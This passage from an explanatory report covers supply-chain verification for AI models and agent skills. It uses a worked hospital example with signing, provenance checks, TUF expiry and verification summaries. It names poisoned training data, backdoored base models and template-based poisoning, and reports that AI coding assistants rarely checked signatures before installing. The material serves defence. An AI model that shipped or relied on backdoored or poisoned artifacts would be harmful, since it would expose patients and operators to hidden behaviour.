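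Cosign had a similar gap. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-22703 Detail*, someone could craft a bundle that passed verification even though its log entry was for a different artifact. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-22703* adds that someone with a stolen key or identity could attach any log entry, leaving the owner unable to audit the signature. A laboratory monitoring the log for misuse of its name would have missed such a signature. Versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4 fixed this.

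### A hospital receives a model and a skill

An acceptance policy is a consumer's written rule for which identities, builders and inputs an artifact must show before use. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes enforcing such a policy at a gate that every artifact must pass before entering a trusted environment for training, fine-tuning or deployment.

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to draft discharge letters, and buys a model and a skill from a small company called Tern. Tern fine-tuned Heron-8B on invented patient letters, then quantized the result to run on the hospital's own machine. The skill contains instructions for laying out a letter and a script that fills in a template. The delivery comes with this evidence:

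| Artifact | Root digest | Signed by | Record of how it was made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron-8B | b46d... | The laboratory | None |
| `tern-letters`, the training data | 8ac1... | Tern | None |
| Tern-8B, the fine-tuned model | 52ee... | Tern | Training record from a rented platform |
| Tern-8B-Q4, the quantized model | e07b... | Tern | Conversion record, with a signed rebuild by another company |
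| `discharge-letters` 1.3, the skill | 3f9a... | Tern | Build record |

The hospital's policy has ten checks, in this order:

1. **Name:** the artifact's name is on the approved list, and the account still has the permanent number recorded there.
2. **Signer:** the signature is valid and comes from the identity recorded for that name.
3. **Files:** the files match the signed list exactly, and the signer skipped nothing that affects behaviour.
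4. **Format:** every file is in a permitted format.
5. **Version:** a signed statement that hasn't expired lists this version as current.
6. **Subject:** the provenance statement is about this root digest.
7. **Builder:** the hospital recognises whoever signed the provenance statement and trusts them at the required level.
8. **Parameters:** the source, workflow, branch and settings have the expected values, and there are no unknown ones.
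9. **Inputs:** each input matches an artifact that passes the same checks.
10. **Content:** the file that will run passes the hospital's own tests, and someone has read the skill.

The order of the checks largely follows CoSAI, which has consumers check the signer's identity against their policy, then the files, then any further claims. This order also saves work because hashing, the slow part, comes after the identity check. The format rule bans pickle, a file format that can run code when a program loads it. CoSAI gives this ban as an example of a condition that no signature covers. The rule on unknown parameters comes from SLSA, which recommends rejecting them because an attacker could use one to change the build.

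The files check has to cover everything that shapes the model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and metadata that succeeds where producers sign only the weights. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs prevents the attack.

| Check | Tern-8B-Q4 | `discharge-letters` 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Pass | Pass |
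| Signer | Pass | Pass |
| Files | Pass, root e07b... | Pass, root 3f9a... |
| Format | Pass | Pass |
| Version | Pass | Pass |
| Subject | Pass | **Fail**, the record is about c1d8... |
| Builder | Pass, because the independent rebuild gave the same bytes | Not run |
| Parameters | Pass | Not run |
| Inputs | Pass for Tern-8B and its data; **no training record for Heron-8B** | Not run |
| Content | Pass | Not run |

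The skill's build record is genuine and comes from Tern's usual builder, repository and branch, but its subject digest, c1d8..., is the root digest of version 1.2. Had the hospital left out the subject check, every other check of the record would have passed, even though the record doesn't cover version 1.3. The hospital can't tell from the evidence whether Tern attached the wrong record by mistake or an intruder signed an altered folder and reused an old record, so it calls Tern at the phone number in its contract. Tern finds an error in its release job and sends the record for 3f9a.... The hospital reruns the whole policy, an engineer reads the skill, and the skill passes.

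The model's chain runs back from e07b... through 52ee... to the signed files of Heron-8B and `tern-letters`, then stops because the laboratory never published a training record. The hospital accepts the model under an exception. Koch wants exceptions to have an exact scope and a time limit, so this one applies only to b46d... and lasts six months. During that time, the model runs without internet access and a doctor approves every letter.

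As Koch recommends, the hospital also stores a receipt with the digests, the policy version, the result of each check and the exception. Then it copies both artifacts to an isolated network. It can still verify the signatures there because they stay with the artifact through mirrors and offline transfers, as *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) points out.

### Which attacks the checks catch

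In the three middle columns below, the consumer accepts any valid evidence of one kind, whoever it comes from. In the last column, the consumer applies the hospital's policy up to the inputs check, without its own tests.

| Attack | Valid signature | Control of the name | Valid provenance | All joined by the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered file with the old signature | **Catches it** | Misses it | **Catches it** | Catches it |
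| Altered file that the attacker signs again | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it if the attacker makes a new record | **Only the combination catches it** |
| Reused name | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | **Only the combination catches it**, because the new owner isn't the recorded signer |
| Lookalike name | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | **Only the combination catches it**, because the name isn't on the list |
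| Stolen signing key | Misses it | Catches it if the thief can't log in to the account | Misses it if the thief makes a new record | Catches it unless the thief can also use the expected builder |
| Old version | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it through the statement of the current version |
| Hijacked builder | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it, though an independent rebuild can catch it |
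| Poisoned data | Misses it | Misses it | Catches only data already known to be bad | The same, but shows which models to recall |
| Malicious producer | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it, but shows which other artifacts to withdraw |

Combining the evidence helps most with verifying names. The new owner of a deleted account's name, as in Unit 42's tests, can prove control of the name and sign with a real identity, but still fails the check because that identity doesn't match the one on record. As with trust on first use, this works only if the identity first recorded is the right one.

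Hijacked builders, poisoned data and malicious producers go undetected because no piece of evidence contradicts another. TanStack's malicious packages, for example, had the expected signer, repository and branch. SLSA's example of a malicious producer involves SpySheriff, a supposed anti-spyware program that was itself malicious, and SLSA offers no solution when the source code is closed. Of the checks on the hospital's list, only its own tests are aimed at such cases, and a backdoor with a rare trigger could easily pass them.

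### Expiry and old versions

The version check depends on short-lived signed statements like those The Update Framework (TUF) provides. Suppose the regional health service uses TUF to run a repository of approved artifacts for its hospitals. TUF splits the work among four signed files, each with its own keys. The expiry periods in this example are invented.

| File | What it contains | Where the keys are | Expires after |
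|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that count for the other files | Offline, with several people | One year |
| Targets | The digests and sizes of approved artifacts | Offline, with release staff | Three months |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | On a protected server | One week |
| Timestamp | The hash and version number of the current snapshot | Online, so that a program can sign it daily | One day |

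The hospital's software downloads the timestamp file first. If the snapshot has changed, it fetches the new one, uses it to find the current targets file, then downloads the artifact and compares its digest. At each step it checks the signatures and the expiry date, and rejects any file whose version number is lower than the highest it has seen.

This stops rollback attacks such as the one on Heron-8B described earlier. It also stops two other attacks that The Update Framework's *Security* describes. In a freeze attack, someone keeps sending yesterday's files so that the hospital never learns of an update, but those files are valid only until the timestamp expires. In a mix-and-match attack, someone combines the new model with an old skill. The snapshot prevents this because it records which versions were in the repository together.

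A thief can do more damage with some keys than with others. The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because it is online, but a thief who has only that key can only hide updates. For the root file, the health service can require signatures from, say, three of five keyholders, so that one stolen key isn't enough to sign a new one.

TUF can also provide the signer link. The holders of the targets keys can delegate part of the repository to someone else, for example everything under `tern-health/` to Tern's keys. Tern can then approve only its own releases, and the health service can revoke the delegation by signing a new targets file without it.

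TUF doesn't solve the problem of the first download. The hospital has to get the right root keys some other way, and a new machine has no record of past version numbers, so only the expiry dates protect it from old files.

Expiry also creates work, because metadata must be re-signed regularly. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls this "by far the most controversial part of TUF", since it addresses a narrow threat. Docker, whose Docker Hub is a major registry for packaged software, used TUF in its optional check, Docker Content Trust. In August 2025, old signing certificates for Docker's own official images began to expire, and users' software didn't refresh its stored copies. Downloads then failed for the users who had turned verification on, and Docker (2025) suggested turning it off as a workaround. Docker plans to shut the service down on 8 December 2026 and recommends newer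 signing tools.

A hospital can limit this risk by setting an alarm well before each expiry date and rehearsing the renewal. It should also treat installing a model differently from running one, so that an expired timestamp blocks new models without stopping those that doctors are already using.

### Checking once for many consumers

Thirty hospitals might want the same model, and few of them have staff who can assess a training platform. A verification summary attestation, or VSA, lets one party do the work for all. A verifier compares the artifact and its attestations with a policy, then signs the result. If the regional health service did this for Tern's model, the summary might look like this:

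```
{
  "_type": "(in-toto statement, version 1)",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "tern-8b-q4",
      "digest": { "sha256": "e07b..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "(verification summary, version 1)",
  "predicate": {
    "verifier": { "id": "(regional health service)" },
    "timeVerified": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
    "resourceUri": "(tern-health/tern-8b-q4)",
    "policy": { "uri": "(clinical model policy 3)",
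                "digest": { "sha256": "90ab..." } },
    "verificationResult": "PASSED",
    "verifiedLevels": ["REGION_CLINICAL_MODEL"]
  }
}
```

SLSA requires a hospital that relies on the summary to confirm the signature, the digest, the statement type, the verifier's identity, the artifact's name, the result and the level. The hospital has to check the result because a summary of a failed verification can also carry a valid signature. It must also accept only particular pairs of signer and verifier, so that one trusted organisation can't issue summaries in another's name.

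Summaries can also protect secrets. Tern could show its private letters and training records only to the health service, and the hospitals would see only the outcome. SLSA's examples include supplier names that must stay confidential and security fixes that aren't public yet. Oracle's *Verification Summary Attestations* describes another use: its tool Macaron can save the result of a resource-intensive verification for later.

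If an intruder or a careless employee at the health service, which acts as the verifier, approves a bad model, all thirty hospitals install it. SLSA warns that a summary gives no protection against this. The summary format lets the verifier list the digest of every attestation it used, so a hospital with the means could ask for those attestations and repeat a few verifications each year.

A summary also goes out of date. If the laboratory discovers next month that Heron-8B has a backdoor, the signature on the December summary will still be valid. SLSA's required steps don't include checking the date, so the hospitals should set a maximum age themselves, or accept summaries only for artifacts that the TUF repository still lists.

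### When upstream evidence is missing

Most chains stop early, as the hospital's did at Heron-8B. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) checked npm, PyPI and two other registries, and found attestations for the latest release of only 2.0 to 6.6% of packages in each. A rule that rejected packages without attestations would therefore block at least 93% of each registry. The figures are better for active projects. *A Difference Without a Distinction* used samples that favoured npm packages that publish often, and found that 43% had provenance on at least one release.

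SLSA accepts that a consumer who checks dependencies will almost always need exceptions, since even a well-documented program may come from a compiler whose own compiler has no record. A useful policy treats three situations differently:

- **Invalid evidence**, such as a wrong digest: reject the artifact.
- **Evidence that has disappeared**, such as a new release without the provenance that earlier ones had: hold it until the producer explains.
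- **Evidence that never existed**: look for a substitute, such as a rebuild, a review or a sandbox, and grant an exception with an end date.

Since November 2025, pnpm, a program for installing JavaScript packages, has had an optional setting that enforces a version of the rule about disappearing evidence by refusing a release with weaker evidence than an earlier one. *A Difference Without a Distinction* tested the setting on the 1,000 most popular npm packages and found that 16 failed to install. In 14 of those cases, the setting blocked semver 6.3.1, a security fix that the maintainers had published by hand for an older version line. Among 997 recently updated packages, 7.6% failed to install.

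The benefit was modest. Only 17.5% of the npm packages in a census of attacks had earlier evidence to compare with. The rule flagged 17 malicious releases in reconstructed attacks, but the attackers could have got 15 of them past it by adding evidence with the access they already had. Waiting a day before installing any new release would have kept out 36 of 41 malicious releases. Waiting also delays security fixes, unless the waiting rule exempts them as Dependabot's does. Still, the comparison suggests that consumers should try this simple rule before a more elaborate one.

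In the same study, an alarm for any change in the full signing identity would have gone off for 75.8% of packages with at least two keyless signatures, largely because the certificate includes the Git branch or tag, and many projects use a new tag for each release. The hospital's list should therefore fix Tern's repository and workflow exactly, and allow the tag to change only as it normally does between Tern's releases.

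### Whether anyone checks

Docker reported that fewer than 0.05% of downloads from Docker Hub used Docker Content Trust. The check was off by default, and ordinary downloads worked without it.

Software developers increasingly leave installation to AI coding assistants, which could in principle check every signature. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) tested whether they do. The study made nine copies of each of six research software projects. Some copies had a valid signature, build attestation, list of components or statement of the project's official channels, and one had all four. Others had a signature or attestation from the wrong party. Three models then had to install the software in 1,920 trials.

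In 9 trials (0.5%), the assistants opened at least some of this evidence before installing. None ran a command to verify it, so they didn't notice the signatures from the wrong party. Requiring approval before each command didn't help, and neither did using a more expensive model. The model that opened the evidence most often cost about 10 cents per trial, while the most capable one cost about a dollar and checked none of it.

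The assistants were asked only to install the software, and they might do much better if explicitly told to verify it. All six projects were research software installed from a local copy, so the rate could differ for ordinary packages. Even so, nine in 1,920 is so low that producers can't expect assistants to notice a signature just because it is there. Shan concludes that the program running the assistant should do the checking. The hospital's gate also checks automatically, so nobody has to remember to use it.

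SLSA also recommends that registries check provenance when a package arrives, which helps every user. But consumers with more at stake should repeat the check in case an intruder takes over the registry.

### False assurance, small producers and recalls

These findings strengthen the critics' objection that npm's check mark may mostly reassure people. False alarms make the problem worse. *A Difference Without a Distinction* reports that 994 public projects using pnpm's rule had exempted semver 6.3.1. The exemption was reasonable because the release was harmless, but people who add exemptions every week may stop reading the warnings.

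The objection is weaker against a policy that automatically compares each piece of evidence with an expected value, because such a policy stops several common attacks however careful the staff are. The hospital can further reduce false assurance by reporting "Files, signer and source as expected; base model's training unknown" instead of the less accurate "verified".

Small producers, such as volunteers who quantize models at home, can sign their models in a few minutes but can't easily pay for protected hardware or an independent rebuild. CoSAI expects producers with better security to win a larger share of the market. That may benefit consumers, but it also rewards companies that can afford the paperwork, whose models aren't necessarily safer. Policies can account for this by requiring less evidence when less is at stake, such as little more than a pinned digest for a student's chatbot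 but everything on the list for a hospital.

Shared build platforms can save much of the work of producing and checking provenance. SLSA's principle is to examine a few build platforms thoroughly and then check their many products automatically. A volunteer who uses such a platform gets a credible provenance record without having to build the system that produces it. This works well for quantization, which runs on ordinary rented machines, and less well for training a large model.

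The best reason to keep joined records is that they help narrow down the cause when something goes wrong. Suppose in March the hospital's agent starts leaving allergies out of its letters. The files still have the root digest e07b..., so nobody has altered the model since its release. The independent rebuild rules out tampering during quantization. The hospital can concentrate on the skill, Tern's training data, Heron-8B itself, and any changes in the patient records that the agent reads.

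If the laboratory then announces that Heron-8B contained poisoned data, the hospital searches its receipts for b46d... and finds every model descended from Heron-8B, including those whose names don't mention Heron. Without the receipts, it would have to write to each supplier and wait for a reply. CoSAI likewise expects auditors to trace a biased model back to the data or step responsible. Its claim that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" goes too far, because a valid signature on a harmful model is good evidence of who released it.

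The search misses any model whose producer didn't record Heron-8B as a source, so the hospital should still ask suppliers whose chains are incomplete.
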